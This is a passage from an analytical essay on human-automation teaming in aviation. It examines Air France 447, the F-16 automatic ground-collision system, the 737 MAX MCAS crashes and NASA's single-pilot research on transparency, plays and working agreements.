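| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again, but the aircraft is still climbing |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds; the pilot applies full thrust and keeps pulling up |
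| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns as the aircraft falls at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea with its nose still raised |

The original fault was brief, with the right-hand speed display wrong for at most 61 seconds. The aircraft needed only moderate corrections, mainly to keep its wings level. Instead, the pilot pulled back abruptly, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. It left the flight envelope in less than a minute. Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning, and nobody in the cockpit identified the stall.

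### Awareness, training and instruments

The co-pilots do not fit the usual description of operators who are out of the loop. In the minutes before the autopilot disconnected, they had discussed the temperature and turbulence, warned the cabin crew and turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid weather. They knew roughly what the flight was doing, but not why the autopilot had disconnected. They lost track of the aircraft's state mostly after taking over, as one struggled to control it and the other read out fault messages. The pilot flying may even have thought they were going too fast. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, by contrast, people lost awareness while the automation was still working.

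Their training partly explains what they did next. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or the procedure for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They had practised stalls in a simulator, but at low altitude and when they expected the warning. An aircraft is much closer to a stall in the thin air at cruising altitude, and a response that works after take-off can make things worse there. The pilot applied full thrust and raised the nose, which resembled the take-off procedure.

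The instruments also misled the crew. The computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but no message showed this. The screen instead listed consequences of the fault, including a maximum speed but no minimum. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The flight director, a pair of bars that show a pilot where to point the nose, vanished and then reappeared, at times indicating that the nose should go up.

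The stall warning stopped in the deepest part of the stall because the computers rejected angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, as he needed to do to recover, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped.

Crews in earlier incidents had met the same fault. The BEA found that they had never applied the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed in cruise, and that almost all who heard the stall warning thought it irrelevant. But those flights did not stray far from their paths, so poor displays and limited training were not enough to cause a crash. On flight 447, the pilot also pulled sharply on the controls and kept pulling. Investigators could attribute the first pull to surprise, but they had several possible explanations for why he continued and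 could not choose among them.

The accident fits the first HAT claim, about too little agency. The pilots had more authority than usual, because the stall protection had gone, but too little practice to use it. Bad information explains the accident equally well, though. A plain message about the airspeeds and a display of the angle of attack might have saved the pilots without extra practice. The investigators recommended regular training in stall recovery at high altitude and asked regulators to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display.

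The accident also gives some support to the third claim, about divisions of work that cannot change. The autopilot went from flying the aircraft to doing nothing when the crew least understood the situation. The procedure for unreliable airspeed relies on setting a suitable nose angle and thrust. A computer could in principle have held these for a minute while it told the crew what had failed, though engineers would have to determine whether that would have been safe with faulty sensors.

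A French court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023, but on 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of involuntary manslaughter. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports that the appeal court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000. Airways' *Air France, Airbus found guilty in AF447 crash* reports that the court thought the companies could have prevented the accident by dealing sooner with known risks, including probe icing and inadequate training. A court can reach that conclusion without deciding how much each cause contributed in the cockpit. In *AF447 flight* (2026), Airbus objected that the ruling contradicted the public prosecutor's submissions and announced a further appeal.

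### A fighter that pulls itself up

The crew of flight 447 had a stall warning and did not act on it. The US Air Force had a similar problem with ground-collision warnings. Fighter pilots sometimes lose their sense of which way is up, or faint in a hard turn when acceleration drains blood from the brain. A warning is useless to a pilot who has fainted, and a disoriented pilot may pull the wrong way. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground.

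The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, Auto GCAS, flies the aircraft instead. Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, describes its steps:

- It takes the aircraft's position and motion from existing sensors, and the shape of the ground ahead from a stored digital map.
- It reduces the terrain to a profile showing the highest point at each distance.
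- It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, allowing for weight, thrust and the delay before the manoeuvre takes effect.
- It compares that path with the profile, including a margin for uncertainty, and starts the manoeuvre at the last moment at which it would still clear the ground.

The autopilot then hands control back. The system does not need the pilot's consent, but the pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog, and can switch it off beforehand. It falls around levels 6 and 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, though the pilot has far less time to veto it than the captain had in the invented diversion.

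Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how a student pilot fainted in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor, in another aircraft, kept radioing him to recover. The jet's computer then rolled it upright and made it climb. The instructor learned that the computer had done this only afterwards, from the recording made in the student's cockpit.

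### Waiting until the last moment

The designers ranked three requirements for the system. The first was to do no harm, so it may manoeuvre only if doing so is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. The second was not to impede the pilot, who may need to fly low, drop weapons or fly close to other aircraft. The third was to prevent collisions. Because of this order, the computer leaves the aircraft to the pilot when its data may be unreliable.

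To meet the second requirement, engineers had to measure when a pull-up was premature. They had earlier tried to define this by height above the ground, but a safe height in level flight may be fatal in a dive, so they switched to time. Test pilots flew toward terrain in various conditions, pulled up when they reached their limit of comfort and rated their anxiety. Engineers used these results to estimate how late a recovery had to begin for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that point and the last point at which a full-strength recovery would clear the ground.

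In an invented example, an F-16 is 8 seconds from hitting a ridge and must start a pull-up within 6.5 seconds to clear it. If pilots would resent a pull-up that starts in the first 5 seconds, the nuisance budget is 1.5 seconds (6.5 − 5). The system has to start the pull-up inside that window despite errors in the map, the aircraft's measured position and the autopilot's flying. If those errors could shift the right moment by 2 seconds, the system could not always clear the ridge without annoying the pilot.

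By 2009, an experimental F-16 fitted with automatic ground avoidance had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years, with more than 40 evaluation pilots. According to Shapiro, the development tests that ended in 2010 added 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. The Air Force began to fit the system to operational F-16s in September 2014. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, two F-16 pilots flew into the ground in the last two months of that year, while the system saved two others within four months of its introduction.

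The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, gives the latest official count as 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, claims 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in *Auto GCAS*, possibly because it updated its page later. Each save is fairly convincing because the system activates only when the pilot has almost no time left. These counts don't give an accident rate, which would also require the number of hours flown and the crashes that the system failed to prevent.

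### Why pilots accepted it

For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots' trust depended most on the absence of false alarms, and also on the system's record in testing. They liked that the system used a manoeuvre they had learned to fly themselves. They also valued two arrowheads on the head-up display, which move toward each other as a collision approaches and meet when the system is about to act. The arrowheads provide only modest transparency, but they show what a pilot most needs to know at that moment.

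The interviews can't show how ordinary squadron pilots would feel. They also came from people close to the project, and Skoog, who managed it, co-authored the paper with the interviewers. More trust is also not always better. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more aggressively, and that the arrowheads could help them judge how close to the ground they can go. Riskier flying would then cancel some of the safety gain.

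Airlines have no equivalent system. Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today (2018) that they had no plans for one in the near future. An airliner cannot pull 5 g, and its passengers may be out of their seats.

### Does it refute the claim about control?

Auto GCAS is a counterexample to a strong version of the claim, that a person must always make the final decision. An unconscious pilot cannot use a veto, and a system that waited for approval would have let the student die. Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* quotes Skoog recalling that fighter pilots told him "Take me out of the loop" when talking about those final split seconds.

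Automatic ground avoidance does not refute the claim that operators with too little control become unable to rescue the system. F-16 pilots fly the whole mission themselves, so they stay practiced and aware, and the computer intervenes for a few seconds in a career, if ever. To test the claim, researchers would need a system that took over the flying for hours and then gave it back, which is closer to what happened on Flight 447.

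Auto GCAS is not much of a teammate either. It has no information about the pilot's goals, and it cannot discuss alternatives or divide the work flexibly. It is closer to Shneiderman's interlock on reverse thrust. Its success is better evidence for carefully limiting a machine's authority than for teaming.

The limits matter because pulling up is right for only one kind of danger. It saves a fast fighter in a dive, but it would have kept the stalled Airbus in its stall. A computer with the same authority could cause a crash if it misidentified the danger.

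### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX had a computer function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. Boeing added it because the aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward and higher. At a high angle of attack, the engine casings produced extra lift that tended to push the nose up, so a pilot approaching a stall would have felt too little resistance in the control column. Certification rules require this resistance to increase as the aircraft nears a stall. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.

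The final report of the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, published in September 2020, describes how Boeing expanded MCAS. The first version was designed for extreme manoeuvres at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the load on the aircraft were high, and it moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and removed the requirement for a high load. It also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because controls must move further at low speeds to have the same effect.

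The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser towards nose-down for up to about ten seconds, by as much as 2.5 degrees. A pilot could interrupt and reverse the movement with a thumb switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. Two full, uncorrected movements could bring the stabiliser close to its nose-down limit.

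On earlier 737s, a pilot could stop the stabiliser running nose-down by pulling the column back. Boeing disabled this for MCAS because a pilot approaching a stall would already be pulling. As at Nagoya, the pilot's natural reaction to an unwanted automatic movement did not stop it.

### The two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that a replacement sensor on the left side read 21 degrees too high. From take-off, the captain's column shook, falsely warning of a stall, and the speed and altitude displays disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

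Neither pilot could have known what was moving the stabiliser, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the agreement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. An alert that should have reported the disagreement between the sensors did not work on this aircraft because a software error had linked it to an optional display.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft the night before, with the same fault. They used two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor, then adjusted the stabiliser with a hand wheel and continued to Jakarta. The fault was therefore survivable even for pilots who had never heard of MCAS, but this crew had a third pilot in the cockpit to help watch and think. Their report to the maintenance staff omitted the shaking column and their use of the switches.

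Within two weeks of the crash, Boeing told airlines that MCAS existed and reminded pilots about the switches. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed just after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the crew used the switches to cut the power, as instructed. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that air pressure on the tail made the hand wheel too hard to turn. The crew appear to have restored the power to use the thumb switch. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

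The engines had stayed at take-off thrust, which increased the plane's speed. At a lower speed, the crew might have been able to use the wheel. American and French investigators later objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Still, the crew had to set both the right switches and the right thrust within a few minutes, while several warnings pointed to other problems.

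### Lost authority or bad engineering?

The design of MCAS best explains why the fault became dangerous. If MCAS had compared the two sensors and stayed off when they disagreed, neither aircraft would have crashed in this way, even if the pilots had known nothing about the system. The crashes also provide little evidence about the dangers of passive monitoring, because MCAS acted only in manual flight, when the pilots were already at the controls and working hard. Overload, the subject of the second HAT claim, fits their situation better than boredom does.

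Better information alone would probably not have prevented both crashes. It might well have saved the Lion Air crew, who lacked an explanation that could have led them to use the stabiliser cutout switches. The Ethiopian Airlines crew had that explanation and used the switches, but then had no practical way to move the stabiliser back.

Both explanations involve the aircraft's certification. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and respond correctly within about four seconds. That assumption helped justify a hazard rating that did not require a second sensor. In September 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Boeing's simulator tests, which had reproduced the stabiliser's movement without the other alerts that a failed sensor would set off. The House committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds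 to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

Boeing's safety case therefore depended on operator agency that its design had weakened. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) had described a wider version of this problem, in which certification relies heavily on a human pilot to handle risks in untested situations. A regulator that counts the pilot as a safeguard has to check that the pilot will have the time, information and physical means to act as one. The pilots' loss of authority was part of the faulty engineering, and treating the two as rival causes understates both.

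### What separated the two interventions

Auto GCAS and MCAS both acted without requiring the pilot's consent, so consent cannot explain why Auto GCAS saved pilots and MCAS killed them. Their designs differed in several ways.

| | Auto GCAS | MCAS as first flown |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to act | The predicted path would hit the ground | One sensor showed a high angle of attack |
| Protection against bad data | Integrity checks before and during the manoeuvre | No comparison with the second sensor |
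| Effect of acting by mistake | Usually a short climb | A push towards the ground |
| When it stopped | After one recovery, when it returned control | It could repeat as long as the reading stayed high |
| What pilots knew | They knew the system, its cue and the manoeuvre | Nothing before the first crash |
| How pilots could stop it | An override, or switching it off beforehand | Brief interruption by thumb switch, or cutting all power to the motor |

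The direction of a mistaken action probably matters most. An unnecessary climb can be dangerous in close formation, but pilots usually survive it, whereas repeated pushes towards the ground soon leave no room to recover. MCAS also offered little benefit compared with Auto GCAS, which acts when the pilot would otherwise almost certainly die. MCAS corrected the feel of the controls in a condition that airline pilots rarely meet, so even a very low rate of false activations was too high.

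In these cases, pilots' knowledge seems to have mattered less than the machine's limits. The unconscious student did not need to know anything, and the Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and still lost control. But the two systems were in such different aircraft that comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed, and knowledge may have mattered a great deal to the Lion Air crew.

When the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, it required a revised MCAS that compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree too much. The system acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. It still acts without the pilots' approval, but it can no longer move the stabiliser so far that they cannot hold the nose up by pulling back on the column. The FAA also required pilots to train for MCAS failure in a simulator.

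## NASA's single-pilot research and the name human-autonomy teaming, 2012–2021

In 2012, NASA began studying what could replace one of the two pilots in an airliner. Its researchers found that pilots and dispatchers did not fully trust a computer's recommendations if they could not see the reasons for them. As the researchers tried to solve this problem, their project on crew size developed into a theory of human-autonomy teaming.

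### Why fly with one pilot?

The main motive for the research was to save money. Walter Johnson (2015), in *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft*, estimated that removing the first officer would cut the cost of a cockpit crew by about half, although new equipment and extra ground staff would offset some of the saving. NASA also hoped to ease a possible pilot shortage. In April 2012, about 70 people from government, industry and universities met at NASA's Ames Research Center in California to discuss single-pilot flight. Most thought it was feasible, but they disagreed about whether it would save money.

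A second pilot shares the work, catches mistakes and can land the aircraft if the first pilot collapses. The risk of a collapse was perhaps the most controversial subject at the meeting. Some participants thought it ruled out single-pilot flight, but most believed health sensors and stricter medical examinations could reduce it enough. Participants also worried that a lone pilot would get bored without a colleague to keep them alert.

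In an early simulator study, airline pilots flew complete flights alone in an existing type of cockpit. Their only errors were missed radio call signs. But they were under more stress than in a two-pilot crew, and they thought they could not have coped alone with bad weather, an unfamiliar airport or a malfunction. The research therefore concentrated on flights in which something went wrong.

NASA's plan was to replace the first officer partly with cockpit automation and partly with a person on the ground. Airlines already employ dispatchers, who plan and follow flights and share responsibility for safety with the captain. Under the plan, ground staff would dispatch many flights and provide a first officer for any flight in trouble. The cockpit computer would have to land the aircraft if the pilot was incapacitated and the link to the ground failed.

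The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) argues that more than a decade of work by NASA and the FAA shows that the risks of single-pilot operations far outweigh the benefits. ALPA is a union with members' jobs at stake, but NASA's own researchers have also stressed what pilots contribute. Werfelman (2018) describes a separate NASA study of different crew sizes, which found that pilots' adaptability was instrumental in recovering from abnormal conditions.

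### Six experiments

Battiste, Lachter and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Automation Teaming*, describe six simulator experiments from the programme. In all of them, participants dealt with problems that forced aircraft to divert.

| Experiment | Date | Participants | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autumn 2012 | 10 two-pilot crews | Pilots side by side or in separate places |
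| 2 | Autumn 2013 | 18 two-pilot crews | Tools to help separated pilots work together |
| 3 | Summer 2014 | 35 airline pilots | Ground helpers with or without earlier knowledge of the flight |
| 4 | Winter 2016 | 5 dispatchers and 5 pilots | A ground station for following many aircraft |
| 5 | Summer 2016 | 4 dispatchers and 2 pilots | The ground station with and without teaming features |
| 6 | Planned for spring 2017 | 12 airline pilots | A cockpit tablet with and without teaming features |

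Thomas Sheridan had suggested the first comparison at the 2012 meeting. Johnson reports no evidence that separation made crews fly worse, but the separated pilots were more often confused about what the other was doing. They were unsure who was flying, whether the other pilot was entering an altitude, and whether a task was finished. Pilots sitting side by side can see each other reach for a dial. The automation was the same in both conditions, so the crews lost this awareness only because they could no longer see each other.

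For the second experiment, NASA built touch panels that showed who was responsible for each task, and added shared charts and a video link. With the panels, crews exchanged more information relevant to their decisions and responded to each other more reliably. But when a captain asked for help, the ground operator concentrated on that aircraft and stopped rerouting the others. Battiste and colleagues concluded that an aircraft in trouble needs a dedicated ground operator. This makes the savings harder to achieve, because they depend on each ground operator serving several flights.

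The third experiment tested whether the helper needed to know the flight beforehand. In one arrangement, an operator who had been following the flight became its first officer and handed their other aircraft to colleagues. In the other, a pilot who knew nothing about the flight or the weather was assigned to it with only a one-line message. Performance, workload and situation awareness did not differ meaningfully between the two arrangements.

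This result counts against the view that people who have not been involved cannot take over. Bainbridge's plant operators had come in early to get a feel for the process, while these helpers managed with almost no warning. However, the helpers joined a captain who had been flying all along and could answer questions, and an operator who takes over from failed automation may have nobody to ask. The experiment may also have missed a small difference.

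### A planner that gave no reasons

From the second experiment on, the ground station included software that recommended where to land. It grew out of the Emergency Landing Planner, which NASA had developed between 2007 and 2012 for the crews of damaged aircraft. In less than ten seconds, the planner considered every runway within 150 miles, treated storms and high ground as obstacles, searched for a path to each runway and ranked the results by risk (Lachter, Brandt and Shively, 2017, *Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming*). In a 2010 test, five teams of pilots made much faster and somewhat better decisions in bad weather when they used it.

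The planner calculated the probability of completing each leg of a route safely as

P(leg) = (P(stable) × P(weather)^S)^D

P(stable) is the probability of flying one nautical mile safely in stable flight, and P(weather) is the same probability in light weather. D is the distance in nautical miles, and S presumably stands for the severity of the weather. The planner multiplied the results for all the legs. It also estimated the probability of a safe approach from factors such as cloud and visibility, and the probability of a safe landing from the wind and the runway's length, width and surface.

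Suppose both probabilities are 0.9999, an invented figure that makes flying unrealistically dangerous. A flight of 100 nautical miles through calm air (S = 0) then has a 99.0% chance of success. The same distance through a storm with a severity of 4 has a 95.1% chance, because 0.9999 is raised to the power of 500 instead of 100. A 150-mile detour through calm air has a 98.5% chance, so the planner would recommend the detour.

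Combining risks in this way produces a useful ranking but hides the reasons for it. A short runway and a stormy route can lower an airport's rank by the same amount, so a pilot who sees only the ranking cannot tell which one did. In the third experiment, almost all the pilots liked having the planner, but most wanted to know more about how and why it made its choices.

For the fourth experiment, NASA adapted the planner to serve many aircraft and to account for medical care, maintenance and passengers' connections as well as safety, and renamed it the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner. Another program checked each flight for bad weather, departures from its route and technical faults, and put the most urgent warnings on a list of aircraft. The ground operators could no longer fly an aircraft themselves. Each operator worked through two one-hour scenarios with about six diversions per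 scenario.

Participants found that the warnings reduced the work of monitoring, and they liked being able to check a recommendation against the airport's weather report. But they had significant problems with the planner's risk ratings. One relied more on personal judgement, explaining, "I was not always sure what the tool was prioritizing". That was sensible, because operators who can't see whether the software has favoured distance over weather can only accept its recommendation or set it aside.

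Battiste and colleagues say that such distrust and uncertainty led them to make the automation act more like a teammate. By July 2016, the group was calling this approach human-autonomy teaming. The group took its definition from a 2007 article on human-automation teams by Haydee Cuevas and colleagues. There were also other names for the approach. In October 2021, Jay Shively gave a talk titled *Man UnManned Teaming (MUMT)*, and in its full title he called human-autonomy teaming "the more acceptable" term.

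### Four problems and three remedies

Lachter and colleagues identify four problems with automation: it is brittle; it leaves operators out of the loop; it is opaque, so operators cannot easily follow what it is doing; and operators trust it too much or too little. Shively (2021), in *Human Autonomy Teaming Architecture (Philosophy)*, associates these problems with a serial arrangement, in which the person operates the machine and the machine does the work. In a team, both work on the task and communicate about it.

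The group looked for remedies in crew resource management, the teamwork training that airlines developed from the 1980s. Shively, Lachter and colleagues (2018) describe its history in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*. As aircraft became more reliable, crews' mistakes came to account for most new accidents. One crew ran out of fuel, and another descended into the Everglades while dealing with a landing-gear light. Airlines began teaching captains to listen to their crews and first officers to speak up. In one routine, a pilot announces an action before taking it, a colleague confirms that it fits the plan, and both watch the result.

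NASA derived three principles from this training, the first of which was transparency. Shively wants an operator to be able to see what the machine is doing, why, and what will happen next. He warns that too much detail overwhelms a pilot, and that reading any explanation takes time.

NASA also called for two-way communication, in which the operator can ask the machine why it chose one airport, how another compares and how confident it is. The operator can also supply facts the machine lacks, such as poor emergency care near an airport. Lachter and colleagues expected such exchanges to make the whole system less brittle, because people could supply what the designers had left out.

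The remaining principle was operator-directed execution, under which the human decides who does what and approves the final action. Operators would delegate by calling plays, as Miller and Parasuraman had proposed. The Pilot's Associate was designed to infer what its pilot wanted, which NASA's researchers wanted to avoid. July 2016 slides by Shively, Brandt and colleagues, *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, ruled out "intent inferencing" in capital letters. Five years later, Shively accepted that some of it was necessary. For example, if a pilot grabs the stick, the machine has to infer that the pilot now wants to fly.

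The 2016 slides illustrate the approach with a fuel leak on a flight from San Francisco to Boston with one pilot:

- A sensor detects an imbalance between the tanks and alerts the pilot and the dispatcher. The pilot asks the software for a diagnosis, and it reports a leak in the left tank.
- The pilot delegates the fuel system to the software, which sets the valves and pumps to use up the fuel in the leaking tank first.
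- The pilot tells the dispatcher that the aircraft needs to divert. The dispatcher gets a route from the planning software and sends it to the pilot, who checks it and agrees.
- The pilot has the software arrange the diversion with air traffic control, then tells it to carry out the new plan.

The software performs much of the work, but the pilot decides when each stage begins. Everyone also has time to talk, which some emergencies don't allow. Lachter and colleagues acknowledge that two-way communication may not suit urgent situations or software without a clear internal structure, such as neural networks. Battiste and colleagues cite Air France 447 as an example of the problem they wanted to solve, but its pilots had less than a minute before the aircraft left its flight envelope.

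### The planner with teaming features

*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2017) describes how NASA built these principles into the ground station for the fifth experiment. If a passenger falls seriously ill on one of the 30 flights an operator is following, the operator calls the "Medical Emergency" play, one of 13 available. A checklist appears with the operator's tasks in white and the software's in blue, and the planner ranks the possible airports.

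The play gives extra weight to the travel time and the distance to medical care. The operator can see these weights on sliders above a table that compares the recommended airports on risk, fuel, arrival time, distance, services and medical care. The table uses ordinary units and words because pilots had found the planner's numerical scores misleading. In one example, the planner recommended Cheyenne, which had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. Denver's airport was closer to the aircraft but farther from trauma care.

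An operator who thinks landing quickly matters more can move a slider to get a new ranking. When the operator and the pilot agree on an airport, the operator sends the route to the cockpit, and the pilot asks air traffic control for approval.

NASA's researchers called this exchange a negotiation, which overstates what the sliders allowed. They changed how much a factor counted but did not correct the facts behind it. An operator who knew that the trauma centre in Cheyenne was full could choose another airport, but could not use a slider to enter that information into the planner.

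The software was also not very autonomous. Battiste and colleagues acknowledge that it only mimicked intelligence, since programmers had supplied all its knowledge. Lyons and colleagues would probably not have considered it an autonomous agent, nor would O'Neill and colleagues, because it followed programmed rules and left people to carry out the diversions. The results are therefore better evidence about how to present recommendations than about how to work with an independent machine.

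### What six operators did with it

Each participant had about three and a half hours of training and then worked through two 50-minute scenarios, one with the teaming features and one without. The version without them still had the planner, the plays and a ranked list of airports, but it lacked the table, the sliders and the on-screen checklist. Accounts differ on whether it also gave reasons for each recommended airport. Brandt and colleagues describe a window with these reasons in both versions, but Strybel, Keeler and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, show the reasons only in the teaming version.

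All six participants preferred the teaming version, with an average rating of 8.5 out of 9. The comparisons below are more informative because they come from ratings and measurements in each condition. Each p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the features had no effect.

| Measure | With teaming features | Without | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the diversions they chose (1–9) | 7.83 | 6.33 | .01 |
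| Willingness to rely on the planner without hesitation (1–9) | 5.67 | 5.17 | .41 |
| Workload during the scenario (1–5) | 1.7 | 2.3 | .07 |
| Time per change of flight plan | 101 seconds | 64 seconds | .026 |
| Time spent looking at the planner | 54 seconds | 28 seconds | .009 |
| Time spent looking at instruments, charts and the national map | 10 seconds | 16 seconds | .06 |

The workload figures, which Shively still presented in 2021, are encouraging but weak. They come from six people who knew which version was new, and the difference just misses the usual threshold for significance (p < .05). The participants' explanations suggest that some of the benefit was real. One said that without the teaming features they were so busy that they sometimes forgot the paper checklist. But an on-screen checklist is ordinary good design and would help even if the software were not a teammate in any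 other way.

The greater confidence is harder to interpret. Operators felt surer of their own choices but were not clearly more willing to rely on the planner. Seeing the planner's reasons may have helped them judge each case, which would be a good result. The detailed table may instead have made them more confident in every choice, good or bad. The researchers would have needed to score the quality of the chosen diversions to tell which explanation was right.

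That omission is more important because each change of plan took 37 seconds longer with the teaming features. An airliner at 450 knots covers nearly five nautical miles in that time. Strybel and colleagues asked whether the extra time led to better decisions but did not answer the question.

Participants spent some of the time adjusting the sliders. When a fire broke out in a lavatory, five of the six changed the weight on distance. Only one or two moved a slider in each of the other events for which Strybel and colleagues report changes. The operators evidently disagreed with the preset weights for the fire, and the software let them change those weights. However, experienced dispatchers might have picked a suitable airport just as well from a plain list.

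Operators with the teaming features also seem to have spent less time on displays unrelated to the planner. Strybel and colleagues had suggested this time as an indicator of how much operators verified the planner's recommendations. If so, transparency may have replaced some independent checking. Operators can see from the table how the planner used its data, but not whether the data are wrong. The difference in viewing time could be due to chance, but it deserves a larger test.

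The operators also reported that they did not always understand the goal of a play, which is a serious problem for a system meant to share goals. They found voice commands unreliable, and the software's spoken messages interrupted people. Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and describe the experiment as an early demonstration to gather feedback.

### The tools move into the cockpit

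For the sixth experiment, NASA put the planner, the alerts and the plays on an electronic flight bag, a tablet that pilots use for charts and documents. Twelve airline pilots each flew three 15-minute scenarios with the teaming features and three without. The pilots significantly preferred the features, but their ratings of situation awareness, workload and trust did not differ between the two conditions.

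Battiste and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that pilots reported lower workload with the tools. Both statements could be true if pilots said the tools saved work when asked directly, but rated their workload similarly in the two conditions. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The comparison of ratings deserves more weight, because pilots who like a tool may overestimate how much it helps them. With only 12 pilots, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

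According to the abstract, the features also increase trust when it is appropriate and reduce it when it is not. To test this, researchers would have to make some of the planner's recommendations wrong and see whether operators rejected those more often. Battiste and colleagues describe no such test, and no experiment in which the planner failed and operators had to manage without it, which is when teaming is supposed to be most useful. The programme showed that professionals liked the tools and would use them, but not that the tools made diversions safer.

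### Working agreements

Operators who follow 30 flights cannot discuss every small change of route. NASA's solution was the working agreement, which resembles an airline's standard operating procedures. Shively and colleagues define it as a package of goals, procedures and responsibilities that people specify in advance and can use quickly when needed. For example, the software may follow a route on its own until it detects a hazard, and must then prompt the operator to decide whether to continue.

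NASA's *Contingency Management with Human Autonomy Teaming* (2018) describes four ways in which the software can respond to a problem:

- **Auto:** it acts and informs the operator.
- **Veto:** it presents a solution and carries it out unless the operator intervenes.
- **Select:** it offers several options and the operator chooses.
- **Manual:** it leaves the task to the operator.

These correspond roughly to levels 7, 6, 3 and 1 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the response can vary from one problem to the next. Users set thresholds for factors such as risk, delay and fuel, and the software checks each possible solution against them.

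In a hypothetical example, a dispatcher lets the software reroute a flight on its own if the change adds no more than 5 minutes and 200 pounds of fuel. For larger changes of up to 15 minutes and 600 pounds, the software must let the dispatcher veto the new route, and beyond that it must offer the dispatcher a choice. If the strictest limit applies, the dispatcher must choose when a detour adds 700 pounds of fuel, even if it adds only 3 minutes.

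The main advantage of working agreements is that people can discuss these limits when they aren't busy. The agreements also combine features of adaptable and adaptive automation, because a person writes the rules and the software applies them. But this is in tension with NASA's principle that only the human carries out the final action. Under "auto", the human made the decision when setting the thresholds, perhaps weeks earlier. If the airline, rather than the dispatcher on duty, sets the thresholds, the dispatcher may have little agency over the result.

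NASA called working agreements "a path to full autonomy". As the software improved and people understood its reliability better, fewer situations would require an operator. This would bring back Bainbridge's problem, since the remaining cases would be rare and probably difficult. NASA recognised that people are very bad at monitoring for rare events, and proposed that the software detect slightly raised risks and call the operator before a situation became serious. Operators would then also handle more of the milder cases, which might keep them in practice. But the software can only report risks it can calculate, so in the invented diversion it would not call the operator early about the blocked runway.

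### Several operators and many aircraft

By 2021 the laboratory was applying the same principles to fleets of uncrewed aircraft, such as delivery drones, air taxis and high-altitude craft that do the work of satellites. In what Shively calls m:N operations, m operators share N vehicles. Each "tactical operator" is the pilot in command of several aircraft, while a "fleet area manager" monitors the fleet's health and the operators' performance and workload.

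Sharing drones among operators helps when two of one operator's drones need attention at once, because a less busy colleague can take one of them. Olsen and Goodrich's fan-out formula does not cover this possibility, because it assumes a single operator. Each handover, however, gives a drone to someone who may know little about it. The helpers in NASA's third experiment coped with unfamiliar aircraft, but they could work with a captain on board, which drone operators cannot do.

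Shively's list of principles had also grown to include shared situation awareness and "meaningful human control", the ability to make informed choices in time to influence what happens. He proposed measuring this control with a questionnaire in which operators rate, from 1 to 7, whether they had enough options, time and information, whether the interface helped, and whether their workload was low enough for them to respond. They also rate their overall control.

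These questions come closer to measuring operator agency than the usual measures of workload and trust do. The answers would reveal when a captain has the right to veto a diversion but too little time to judge it. But because the questions rely on the operator's opinion, they partly measure the operator's sense of agency.

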